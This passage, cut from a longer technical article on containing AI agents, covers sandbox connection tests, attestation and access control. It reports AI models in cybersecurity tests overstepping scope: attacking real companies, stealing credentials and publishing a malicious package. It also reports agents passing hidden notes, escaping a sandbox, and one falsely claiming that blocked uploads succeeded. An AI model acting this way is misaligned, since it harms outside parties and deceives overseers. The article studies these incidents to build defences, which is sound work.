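| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Direct connection from the test container | It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user account. | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding. |
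| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Credentials it found during the task | It published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. | The package registry removed the package within about an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another. |
| Internal research model (one run) | Through target machines that had internet access | After its target shut down, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company's systems. | It recognised that the company was real and stopped. |
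| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run, found later) | The same route as the research model | It entered an outside organisation's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. | It used up its token budget. |

Unlike OpenAI's agents, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes, the models did not need to break out.

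Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet access path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It lists validation among several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In September it said it believed the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

A connection test from the model's own machine would probably have exposed the open route in the Opus 4.7 runs, but it might have passed in the two incidents where the route led through another machine. Finding those routes would have required also testing the machines that the model could reach.

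Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. For example, when researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned more often that it might be real but acted much as before. It abandoned the original upload plan only when researchers inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

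Instructions in the prompt were a weak substitute for closing the network with a firewall rule, which works equally well at any point in a run. When researchers inserted a reminder to contact only the named systems, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. These were replays of a run already under way, so the rates might differ for a reminder given at the start.

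The policy matters even when internet access is intentional. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in these tests.

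Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out stricter rules, which also apply to outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can contact only the interface of the model being tested, and the access keys are kept outside it. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because telling the model it has no access misleads it if that turns out to be false.

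### Connection tests for the library upgrade

Before the agent pushes its branch, the supervising program tests the network policy from inside the sandbox, starting each test the same way as the agent's commands. The company has set up a harmless server outside its network, called probe.example here, to receive forbidden connections. The supervising program first confirms from another machine that the server answers on every protocol the tests use. Otherwise, a connection might fail because the server was down, and the policy would seem to work.

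| Attempt from the sandbox | Expected result | Where to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the branches of company/billing | Succeeds | The proxy log shows that it added the task token, and the service log names the agent and the developer |
| Read company/reports | The proxy refuses | Proxy log; no request in the service log |
| Push a branch called scratch/test to company/billing | The proxy permits the request, but the service refuses it | Both logs; no new branch |
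| Read company/billing with a test account's token | The proxy refuses | Proxy log; no request from that account in the service log |
| Look up probe.example | No address returned | Resolver log; no query at the domain's own name server |
| Open probe.example through the proxy | The proxy refuses | Proxy log; no connection at probe.example |
| Connect directly to the server's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses | Both fail | No connection at probe.example |
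| Send a UDP packet and a ping to the server | Neither arrives | Record of incoming packets at probe.example |
| Contact the cloud metadata address | Refused | Proxy or firewall log on the host |
| Open an approved test name that redirects to probe.example | The first request succeeds and the second fails | Proxy log shows both; no connection at probe.example |
| Open an approved test name that points to a private address | The proxy refuses after the lookup | Proxy log; no connection at an internal test server |

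The last two tests need a name that the policy approves and the company controls. The supervising program can run them in a separate sandbox with the same proxy and one extra rule, so the agent's own policy stays unchanged.

The result a program sees inside the sandbox can be misleading. A tutorial from Docker Workshop treats a 403 status code as a refusal by the proxy, and 200 or 404 as an answer from the destination. That works for its examples, but a destination can also return 403. The tutorial also shows that a blocked request can begin with a successful connection to the proxy, so a test that checks only whether a connection opens would wrongly report a leak. A UDP packet can reach its destination without any reply, so the lack of a reply does not show that the firewall blocked the packet.

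Logs kept outside the sandbox are enough to resolve most of these cases. Collabnix points out that Docker's proxy log shows every request the proxy handled. The log does not include traffic that bypassed the proxy, so the tests also need the records at probe.example.

If a forbidden connection succeeds, the supervising program should destroy the sandbox and correct the policy before creating another. If the permitted read fails, the refused connections are only weak evidence that the policy works. During installation and testing, when the policy refuses everything, the normally permitted read should fail too, so the supervising program needs a separate set of expected results for that stage.

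A fixed list covers only the routes somebody thought of. Anthropic also asks outside testers to have the model itself look for ways out of the sandbox before an evaluation, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. The testers should run this search under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

The company's test servers may also install the new library and run its code once the agent has pushed its branch. If those servers have open internet access, a malicious library can send data out from there, even though the agent's sandbox passed every test. The company should attempt the same forbidden connections from its test servers before it lets them build the branch.

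## Proving that the running sandbox is the approved one

The supervising program can now check the image, packages, mounts, process rights and network policy of the sandbox used for the library upgrade. But some of these checks are stronger than others, and the sandbox can change a second after it passes them. The code-hosting service also cannot inspect the sandbox before it accepts the agent's push.

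### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about a sandbox comes in four grades, listed from weakest to strongest. The example is a network policy that should refuse every connection.

| Grade | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Declared setting | The policy file refuses all connections | The system may have ignored the file, or another rule may override it |
| Effective setting | The proxy's rules in force refuse all connections | Some traffic may bypass the proxy |
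| Passed negative test | A program in the sandbox tries to reach probe.example and fails | The server may be down, or a packet may have arrived without a reply |
| Observation from outside | probe.example was running and received nothing | Other routes may be open |

A negative test is an attempt at a forbidden action to confirm that it fails. In Anthropic's evaluation incidents, "no internet access" was only a declared setting.

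The weaker grades are still needed alongside the stronger ones. A failed connection tests only one destination, while a rule that refuses everything by default also covers destinations nobody tried. The failed connection shows that the rule works in at least one case. Observations from outside the sandbox matter most once the library's code has run, because hostile code can falsify results inside it but not the log at probe.example.

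### Check first, then start

The supervising program should finish its checks before the agent can do anything:

1. It loads the approved values from a place that no sandbox can write to.
2. It creates the sandbox with a harmless waiting process instead of the agent, and without any credentials.
3. It reads the effective settings, from the host where possible, and compares them with the approved values.
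4. It runs the negative tests, along with a few permitted operations that should succeed, and collects the outside observations.
5. It removes the test files and processes, then confirms that the settings still match.
6. It signs a record of the results and stores it outside the sandbox.
7. It starts the agent in this same sandbox and releases any credentials to the proxy.

If a check fails or gives no clear result, the supervising program destroys the sandbox. Releasing credentials last means that a faulty sandbox has none to leak.

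Installing and testing the library upgrade requires no credentials. The fresh sandbox for the push goes through the same procedure, except that the proxy must receive the task token just before the connection tests that use it, while the agent is still waiting.

For the first sandbox, the record might contain these lines:

| Item | Approved | Found | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime image | Digest 5f2a | Same | Effective setting: digest of the running image |
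| Packages | Five archives in the lock file | Same five, all hashes match | Effective setting: hashes recalculated on the host |
| Mounts | /, /work and /tmp writable; /packages read-only | Same | Outside observation: a write to /packages failed and left no file on the host |
| Process rights | User 1000, group 3000, no capabilities, no new privileges, system-call filter | Same | Negative test: an attempt to create a user namespace failed |
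| Network policy | Refuse everything | Same | Outside observation: probe.example was running and received nothing |

The record also needs the time, the sandbox's identifier, the policy version, and the names of the agent and the developer. CoSAI recommends giving related log entries a shared identifier. Someone investigating the pull request could then trace it back to this record and see which checks the sandbox passed.

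### When a passed check goes stale

At launch, the packages line covers only the archives. After the agent installs them, a script may change the installed files, and the line then no longer describes everything in the sandbox. Such a change away from the approved state is called drift. The underlying problem is "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU), in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result.

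Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem in agents' tool calls. For instance, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and book it after somebody else has taken it. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, of which they judged 56 to be vulnerable. They tested three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
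- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% in the agent's plans.
- Merging a risky pair into a single tool cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

With all three defences, the share of runs containing such a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank by 95%. Across 66 tasks, the first result means about five flawed runs instead of eight, which could be chance. The benchmark also tests tool calls, not sandbox settings. Still, shortening the gap clearly worked better than trying to detect the risk. The launch procedure likewise shortens the gap by starting the agent in the sandbox it has just checked, not in a new one with the same settings.

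Some gaps are unavoidable, so the supervising program has to repeat its checks. Besides checking packages after installation and before the push, it has to rerun the affected tests when a mount or network rule is added. After a sandbox resumes from a snapshot or leaves a warm pool, the program has to check all five items, not only the image.

Long tasks also need regular checks, but drift can go unnoticed between them. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the Confidential Space service fetches new evidence about a running workload every hour. The library upgrade has only an hour, so it might get a single check on that schedule. CoSAI recommends validating an agent's identity and the claims attached to it at every critical operation, which for this task would be the push.

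*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for continuously monitoring agents on supercomputing clusters. A program on each machine observes the agent's system calls and sends signed evidence to a central verifier (every second in the tests). The verifier compares this evidence with the files, destinations and tools permitted for the task. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

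AEGIS detected all four types of attack in the tests, with a median delay of less than a second, and raised no false alarms on the harmless workflows. However, the rules on permitted behaviour alone caught only 75% of attacks. Catching the rest required patterns from known attacks, which a new attack might not match. A program can also send out a password in far less than a second, so monitoring cannot replace a closed network.

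### What a run of passed tests supports

Companies can take some of their negative tests from *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025), which contains 51 tests for environments that run code written by language models. Nineteen tests try to collect information about the system and its files, 17 try to read or change files and permissions, eight try to contact the outside world, and seven try something destructive, such as filling the disk.

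The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code under gVisor as an ordinary user and blocks nearly all network traffic. It stopped every outside connection and every destructive operation. But the tests could read environment variables containing keys and internet addresses, which prompted a review of whether the container needed them. On a research laptop without a sandbox, every outside connection succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

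The laptop results also help validate the tests. SandboxEval records "denied" whenever a test does not return the expected result, so a buggy test could make a sandbox seem secure. If the same test succeeds on an open machine, a bug is a less likely explanation for a "denied" result in the sandbox.

To avoid damage, the researchers did not perform the riskiest operations. For example, instead of changing a file, they checked whether the user had permission to change it and inferred what would happen. These results are therefore evidence of an effective setting, the second grade. A disposable sandbox would allow real attempts. The suite is also limited to Linux and Python and includes no attempt to escape through a kernel flaw.

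Repeated tests can put a limit on how often random faults occur. Suppose the firewall sometimes loads too late, so that a fraction p of launches start with an open network. If the launches are independent, the probability that n launches in a row pass the test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is about 3% after 100 launches without a fault and about 0.1% after 3,000.

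The trials have to be independent and resemble the launches the company cares about. Repeating one connection test 3,000 times in the same sandbox adds little, because the same rule blocks it every time. The 51 tests in SandboxEval do not count as 51 trials either, since each tests something different.

The bound does not apply to an adversary who searches for the untested case. Suppose a policy accidentally leaves one destination in 10,000 open. A tester who tries 300 destinations at random has a 97% chance of missing it, and would correctly conclude that fewer than about 1% are open. But an attacker needs only that one destination and can keep using it once they find it. OpenAI's agents shared such discoveries with one another.

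### Attestation, step by step

So far, only the supervising program has used the evidence. Attestation is signed evidence from a trusted component about what software or settings are running, and it lets somebody on another machine check them. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the general architecture, in which an attester produces evidence, a verifier evaluates it, and a relying party acts on the result. On a machine with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip, the process works like this:

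1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it. The firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can measure an application. If a layer measured itself, a tampered version could report a false result.
2. **Chained hash.** The TPM adds each measurement to a register. As Intel explains, it joins the register's old value to the new measurement and hashes the result, so that new value = H(old value ‖ measurement). The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. A tampered kernel changes it, and software that runs later cannot feasibly restore the expected value.
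3. **Signature.** The verifier sends an unpredictable number called a nonce. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a private key that, according to MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity*, never leaves the chip.
4. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values, the values it expects from approved software. It also relies on the manufacturer's assurance that the chip protects its key.
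5. **Decision.** The relying party, such as the code-hosting service, applies its own policy to the verifier's result.

The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old signature but does not show that the measurements are recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may have collected them at startup, long before signing them, and that its state can change immediately afterwards. Verifiers can also mishandle freshness, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports such a flaw in an open-source verifier.

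Measuring a machine as it starts does not prevent its owner from reading the sandbox's memory later. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a region that the hardware protects even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor can sign a report of what was loaded there. The host still needs a sandbox to protect it from the code, and an agent in a trusted execution environment can still leak everything it can read if the network is open.

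Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. They ran the filter and an OpenClaw agent in an enclave, a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. The hardware measured the filter and the program around it, but not the developer's private agent, which loaded afterwards. For each answer, the enclave produced a signed document containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer.

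The users' check detected all ten simulated changes to the filter's code, all 100 to the document and all 100 to the answer. Ten detections alone would be weak evidence that the check catches code changes, since the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still 26%. The hash function is a better reason for confidence, because it makes it infeasible to alter the code without changing the measurement.

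The enclave made the filter and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the agent. Jin and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of safety, because one of the filters they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content. The unmeasured agent might also bypass the filter if it could run arbitrary commands inside the enclave.

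### Identity for a running program

A service usually needs to know which program sent a request, and a hash alone is an inconvenient name. SPIFFE is a standard for giving running programs identities that other programs can verify. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, software that issues these identities in two stages. A helper program on each machine first proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider. When a program requests an identity, the helper identifies the calling process through the kernel. It then compares the process's properties, such as its user ID or file path, with those an administrator registered, and provides a signed identity document only if they match.

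The value of this identity depends on the registered properties. If the only registered property is user ID 1000, any program running as that user on the machine can get the identity. *Docker Workload Attestor*, SPIRL's documentation for a commercial product, recommends using the image's configuration digest, because a tag can be moved to a different image. Even then, an agent can hold a valid SPIFFE identity while running a compromised model or in a tampered environment, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out. Hardware attestation of the machine can reveal some of this tampering.

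The agent can change too. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes comparing the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions before an agent runs. Its simulation made this check only once, when a request first arrived, and did not measure the container or the host. The five lines of the launch record cover the sandbox but not the model or the prompt.

### Making access depend on a verified sandbox

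An access decision can depend on the state of the sandbox. In an example from AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, a data-processing role may use an encryption key only if a signed attestation document contains the approved image digest. Without a valid document, AWS refuses the request even if it comes from the right role. AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for attested platforms* explains that AWS encrypts any secret it returns so that only the attested enclave can read it.

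The same approach works for access tokens. Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* describes a workload that submits its attestation and receives a token only if the measurements match the policy. The server that issues the tokens checks the attestation, so a service that accepts them can benefit from attestation without supporting it itself.

For the library upgrade, the authorisation server could add conditions to the permission to push, again in a simplified notation:

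```
permit:     push   company/billing, new branches named upgrade/*

only if:    the host runs an approved supervising program
            a signed launch record shows all five checks passed
            both are less than five minutes old

otherwise:  deny
```

The host's attestation covers the supervising program, and the supervising program signs the launch record. This extends the chain of measurements by one layer.

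The launch record is necessary because attestation services do not usually cover all five items. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists what a Confidential Space policy can check, including the container's image digest and signatures, and whether somebody has changed its start command or environment variables. It lists nothing for mounts, process rights or network policy.

CoSAI adds a safeguard against stolen credentials. The trusted execution environment generates a pair of keys, and the attestation ties the public key to the measurement. The agent then receives a short-lived credential bound to that measurement. If services also require proof that the caller holds the private key, a copied credential is useless elsewhere. In the library upgrade, the proxy would hold the private key, so the attestation has to cover the proxy too.

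In the earlier model of remaining harm, this removes effects from P for anyone using the token outside the approved sandbox, but not for a malicious library inside it.

If a later attestation fails, CoSAI wants the agent blocked from high-impact actions and its credentials revoked.

### What attestation depends on

A policy that omits one condition can undo much of this protection. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), a review commissioned by Google, found no major vulnerabilities in the design or implementation of Confidential Space. But it warned that a customer might write an access policy that checks the workload without requiring the production version of the system underneath. That policy would also accept the debug version, which allows remote logins, so an attacker could log in and steal the access token. The review found no existing control against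 this mistake.

The reference values also need protection. Pey and colleagues describe how someone who could change them might make altered firmware pass verification, and suggest requiring several people to approve each change.

Strict reference values can also cause long tasks to fail verification. Google Cloud advises against requiring the latest system image for such tasks, because a workload will fail its next check if Google publishes a newer image while it is running.

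The hardware and its keys are part of the trusted computing base. According to Birkholz and colleagues, an attacker who compromises an attestation key, or the process that installs it at the factory, can forge evidence. The verifier would then accept a false measurement because its signature is valid.

Like a matching image digest, genuine evidence identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If somebody finds a serious flaw in an approved image, its digest must be removed from the reference values.

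## Which control stops which failure: the evidence compared

The table below lists failures from the earlier sections and the effect each control would have had on its own. "Prevents" means the harm does not happen. "Limits" means it happens but is smaller or easier to undo, and "misses" means the control makes no real difference. Where the effect depends on a setting, the cell includes that setting.

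| Failure | Access decision | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cancels a stranger's gym reservation | Prevents, if the service checks who owns the reservation | Misses |
| An agent reuses a permission after the subtask that needed it | Prevents, if the permission ends with the subtask | Misses |
| A developer uses a powerful shared agent to change a database that is off limits to the developer | Prevents, if the database checks both identities | Misses |
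| An agent uses a colleague's credential from a nearby file | Misses | Prevents, if the file is not mounted |
| An agent deletes the only backup while tidying a folder | Misses | Limits, if the agent works on a copy |
| A library's installation script is hostile | Limits, through a narrow token | Limits |
| A test loops forever | Misses | Limits |
| A planted Git hook runs later on the developer's computer | Misses | Prevents, with a private clone |
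| A pasted phishing prompt sends out cloud credentials | Misses | Prevents, if it hides the file or blocks the address |
| Hidden instructions upload files through an approved domain | Misses | Misses, unless the proxy also checks the account |
| An agent copies a confidential passage into text it may publish | Misses | Misses |
| A hacking test has internet access by mistake | Misses | Prevents, if the network is really closed |
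| Agents leave one another notes on a shared package proxy | Limits, if they may only read | Misses |
| A kernel flaw lets code out of a container | Limits, through narrow credentials | Misses, unless the sandbox has its own kernel |
| A policy names the wrong repository | Misses | Misses |

Either sandboxing or access authorisation could be credited with stopping the upload through the approved domain, because Anthropic's fix sits on the sandbox's network route but authorises or refuses each request.

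If code escapes its container, a narrowly scoped token still limits what it can do to remote services. This protection is weak if the host holds stronger credentials, because the escaped code may find them.

Read-only access only limits the notes on the package proxy, since OpenAI's agents could still leave messages in directory names.

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) has a similar matrix, which also lists the risk that remains after each control. Controls against escapes still leave unknown kernel flaws and misconfiguration, and data can still leak through legitimate tool access despite access policies and tokens. Neither matrix shows how common each failure is, so the number of rows that favour a control is weak evidence for it.

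### Finer policies or stronger boundaries

Some developers argue that finer access policies would prevent more harm than stronger isolation. They reason that most harm comes through actions the agent has permission to take, and that a stronger boundary leaves those permissions unchanged. CoSAI's list of recent incidents provides some support for this. In most of them, the agent used network access that somebody had granted on purpose or left open by mistake, rather than escaping containment.

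However, "permitted" can mean that the task needed the access or only that nothing blocked it, and the two cases need different remedies. The gym's booking service needed a finer rule, while a connection left open by mistake needs a closed network and a test that it is closed. CoSAI itself classes Mythos 5's publication of a malicious package as a containment failure. The argument for finer policies is therefore much stronger when the task needed the access.

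A policy also has to be enforceable. Willison (2026) distrusts lists of approved commands and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do. Snowflake's Cortex agent, for example, ran a supposedly safe command without approval and so executed malware. Willison also reports an attack on Claude Code's auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims an 80% success rate. In a few runs the agent detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command it used to do so. Supporters of finer policies can reply that both examples involve weak kinds of policy. A booking service that compares two account numbers does not have to interpret a shell command or rely on a model's judgement.

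The argument for isolation is that it limits the damage an agent can do. Anthropic divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. An isolation boundary limits damage even from causes that no policy author thought of.

Boundaries can also fail. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even a virtual display gives such an agent more to attack. CoSAI describes a test of nine leading models in a hardened sandbox. Some found a gap in the sandbox's system-call filter that the kernel's documentation had warned about for a decade, then reached the internet through the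 one service the sandbox had to leave open. Newer models in the test did not find the gap. CoSAI thinks safety training may explain this, but warns that fine-tuning can remove the effect.

One answer is that these sandboxes were not good enough. The security engineer Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an open model from 2025 could have made an escape like the one at OpenAI in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Researchers are also designing stronger sandboxes. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent's virtual machine a companion that handles all its network and storage traffic. The two run in separate trusted execution environments, and the host takes no part in the traffic. This design makes escape harder, but the companion still needs rules about which requests to let through.

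CoSAI considers containment and authorisation "equally load-bearing", because each addresses failures that the other cannot. Its threat model is the insider, somebody with access and skill, whatever their intentions. Treating the two controls as equal is persuasive as a general rule, but it doesn't help a company decide which to improve first. In the earlier model of remaining harm, an effect must be both within reach (R) and accepted by the resource (P). A booking agent that runs no code gains little from a sandbox, since its harm comes through the one service it must reach. A finer authorisation policy adds little for an agent that tests downloaded code without credentials. The agent upgrading the library runs unfamiliar code and holds a token, so it needs both controls.

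### Agents that influence one another

Green raises a problem that affects both controls. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in their shared package cache changed what other agents did, even though each agent had its own sandbox. Green argues that a worm needs only a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the message on. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will spread self-replicating instructions, although nobody has yet seen this outside a test. If email, Slack or shared documents replaced the package cache, such a message could travel between the personal agents of people who have never met.

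The argument depends on the agents sharing a channel, treating text from it as instructions, and being able to write to it. A company can do without a shared package cache, but an email assistant has to read and send messages. An access policy could restrict the recipients, but a worm can still spread through legitimate contacts.

The best reply to Green is that the controls can still slow a worm. An agent that may only draft messages, or that needs approval to write to a new person, passes on fewer copies. A sandbox also limits what a hijacked agent can do on its own machine. Neither control removes the underlying weakness that the model may obey text it was only supposed to read. Closing channels is also hard. Green notes that in September, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used domain-name lookups to contact an outside chatbot.

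### Rashidi's review of 39 papers

These arguments would be easier to settle if researchers had tested the two controls against each other. Rashidi looked for such tests in July 2026, reviewing papers from January 2023 onwards on the boundary between an agent's decisions and the system that carries them out. Rashidi searched arXiv and the wider web, checked each paper's details against its abstract page, and assigned it to one of 17 categories by its main mechanism. Of the 39 papers, 31 date from 2025 or 2026.

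Five of the papers propose isolation systems. IsolateGPT separates third-party apps and lets them interact only through defined interfaces, and ceLLMate restricts browser agents by filtering their web requests. A third system wraps an agent's actions in reversible transactions. DeltaBox is mainly about fast snapshots, and AgentBay is mainly about letting a person take over from the agent.

The six access-control papers include PORTICO, SEAgent and the Open Agent Passport. Of the other three, AgentBound gives tool servers permissions modelled on Android's, and FORGE writes policies in a formal language and enforces them with a reference monitor. The last proposes decisions beyond yes and no, such as releasing a summary of a document instead of the full text.

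None of these 11 papers compares its system with one from the other group on a shared benchmark, so they don't show whether PORTICO or IsolateGPT would stop more of the same attacks, or whether using both would be better than using either alone.

Rashidi acknowledges that some papers fit several categories and that the search was not exhaustive. The review may therefore have missed a paper that contains a comparison. Rashidi suggests running a few systems from each group on an existing benchmark, such as SandboxEscapeBench, which contains deliberately weakened containers. SandboxEscapeBench would favour the isolation systems, because a policy about who owns a reservation would never apply in a test of container escapes.

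### A direct comparison

In November, Singh and Srinivasa published *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the closest thing to the missing comparison. They gave a coding agent small repository tasks, some of which contained planted instructions to leak a secret or change a protected file. A guard checked each tool call before it ran. The sandbox had no network access and made protected files read-only.

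When the researchers combined the controls, they added a mediator, a program on the host that sends any web request the guard has approved. Without it, the sandbox would have blocked every upload. They ran a pilot and then a larger set of tasks:

| Configuration | Pilot: attacks causing harm | Pilot: ordinary runs completed | Larger set: attacks causing harm | Larger set: ordinary runs completed |
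|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Both, with a mediator that checks content | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone stopped all the harm but also every ordinary task that needed the network. Combining the controls allowed those tasks to run again, but it also allowed some of the leaks, because the guard approved requests to the right service without checking their contents and the mediator delivered them. The content check in the last row blocked any request containing a complete line from the secret file, but missed an attack that sent only part of a line.

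In this experiment, both controls together allowed more harm than the sandbox alone. A follow-up with two existing products, SafeAgents and OpenShell, showed that the new route was the cause. With both products and no mediator, none of the nine valid attack runs caused harm, but the agent completed only two of four ordinary runs. With the mediator, it completed all four, but two of seven valid attack runs caused harm. Twelve of the 80 runs had no valid result because the guard's model-based checker failed.

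The researchers also tried a mediator that accepted only a few exact messages. It blocked both attacks but also rejected both legitimate uploads, because a line break in them was written differently. A more tolerant version accepted the uploads and still blocked the attacks, so most of the lost work came from a formatting rule rather than from checking content.

All of these numbers are small. Singh and Srinivasa used one local model, wrote the tasks themselves and ran each one twice, so two harmful runs can be the same failure repeated. In the pilot and the larger set, the sandbox configurations also included a check that could refuse some calls before they ran, so the results don't isolate the sandbox's effect. The experiment shows how a combination can fail, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

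In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a fixed check before execution reduced the share of 117 attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 43.6%. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues tested controls on synthetic requests, adding one layer at a time. The share of attacks blocked was 6.2 percentage points higher with an external policy than with role-based rules. Most of that gain came from a rule that a request may only access data belonging to the requester's own organisation, which is close to the check the gym lacked. The rest of the policy added 2.3 points.

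Ali and colleagues only simulated the isolation layer, so their study provides no evidence about containment. Their policy rules blocked 88.9% of the harmful goals the researchers could test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents under attack. One attack that got through sent a phishing link to a genuine colleague. The rules allowed the recipient, and only the text was malicious.

### What the controls cost

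IsolateGPT (2024) added less than 30% to the running time of most test queries, but models and isolation software have changed so much since then that the figure is now mainly of historical interest. DeltaBox takes or restores a snapshot in under ten milliseconds. In the prototype by Ali and colleagues, policy and signature checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds for 99% of requests, not counting network delays or a separate policy server.

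Lost work and interruptions are harder to avoid. Ali and colleagues' policy wrongly refused about 4% of legitimate requests. A stricter risk threshold would have blocked another 8.4% of attacks but refused another 13.9% of legitimate requests. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a simulated sandbox boundary blocked six of 54 harmless tasks, after correction for five the simulation had misclassified.

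*Flowsh* (2026) measures both task completion and approval requests. Flowsh is a command shell that tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, much like the "strings on information" that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted in 1975. The paper compares it with a strict sandbox, which never asked for approval, and a lax one, which asked often. The strict sandbox completed 47.1% of the office-style tasks and 1.9% of those in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Flowsh completed about 88% of the office tasks and 68% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. The lax sandbox completed 8 to 10 percentage points more than Flowsh, but made 5.8 times as many approval requests per completed office task and 22.5 times as many in Terminal-Bench.

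Some checks can make up for the work they add by catching ordinary mistakes. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a compiler to check an agent's code before any of it runs, and the check can cover which tools and data the code may use. On a search benchmark, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated programs, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per query. On a separate set of 392 tasks, the agent solved 76.0%, about as many as an ordinary agent. The rejections include ordinary programming errors, so they are not all due to access control.

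### The experiment that would settle it

A full comparison would run the same tasks and attacks in four configurations: neither control, access control alone, the sandbox alone, and both. If combining the controls requires a new route, as it did for Singh and Srinivasa, a fifth configuration should use both controls without that route.

The choice of tasks could decide the result in advance. A benchmark full of gym bookings would make the sandbox look useless, and one full of malicious software packages would make access policies look useless. The tasks should come from records of real work and include harmful actions that no attacker prompted. The benchmark should report results separately for each kind of failure. Attackers should know which controls they face, because an attack written for an unprotected agent is a poor test of a protected one.

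Researchers should judge harm from changed files and the receiving services' records, not from the controls' logs or the agent's description of what it did. In Singh and Srinivasa's test of exact messages, the agent claimed after every refusal that its upload had succeeded. In another of their tests, the automatic scoring missed three leaks because the agent had encoded the secret.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a service's policy by replaying the exact request an agent has already produced, which removes the chance variation between runs. This would be a useful addition to live runs, but they are still necessary because a replay cannot show what the agent would do after a refusal.

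Suppose the experiment produced these results. All the numbers are invented:

| Result (invented) | Neither | Access control only | Sandbox only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs per 100 attacks | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, of 100 | 90 | 85 | 70 | 82 |
| Approval requests per 100 ordinary tasks | 0 | 60 | 5 | 15 |

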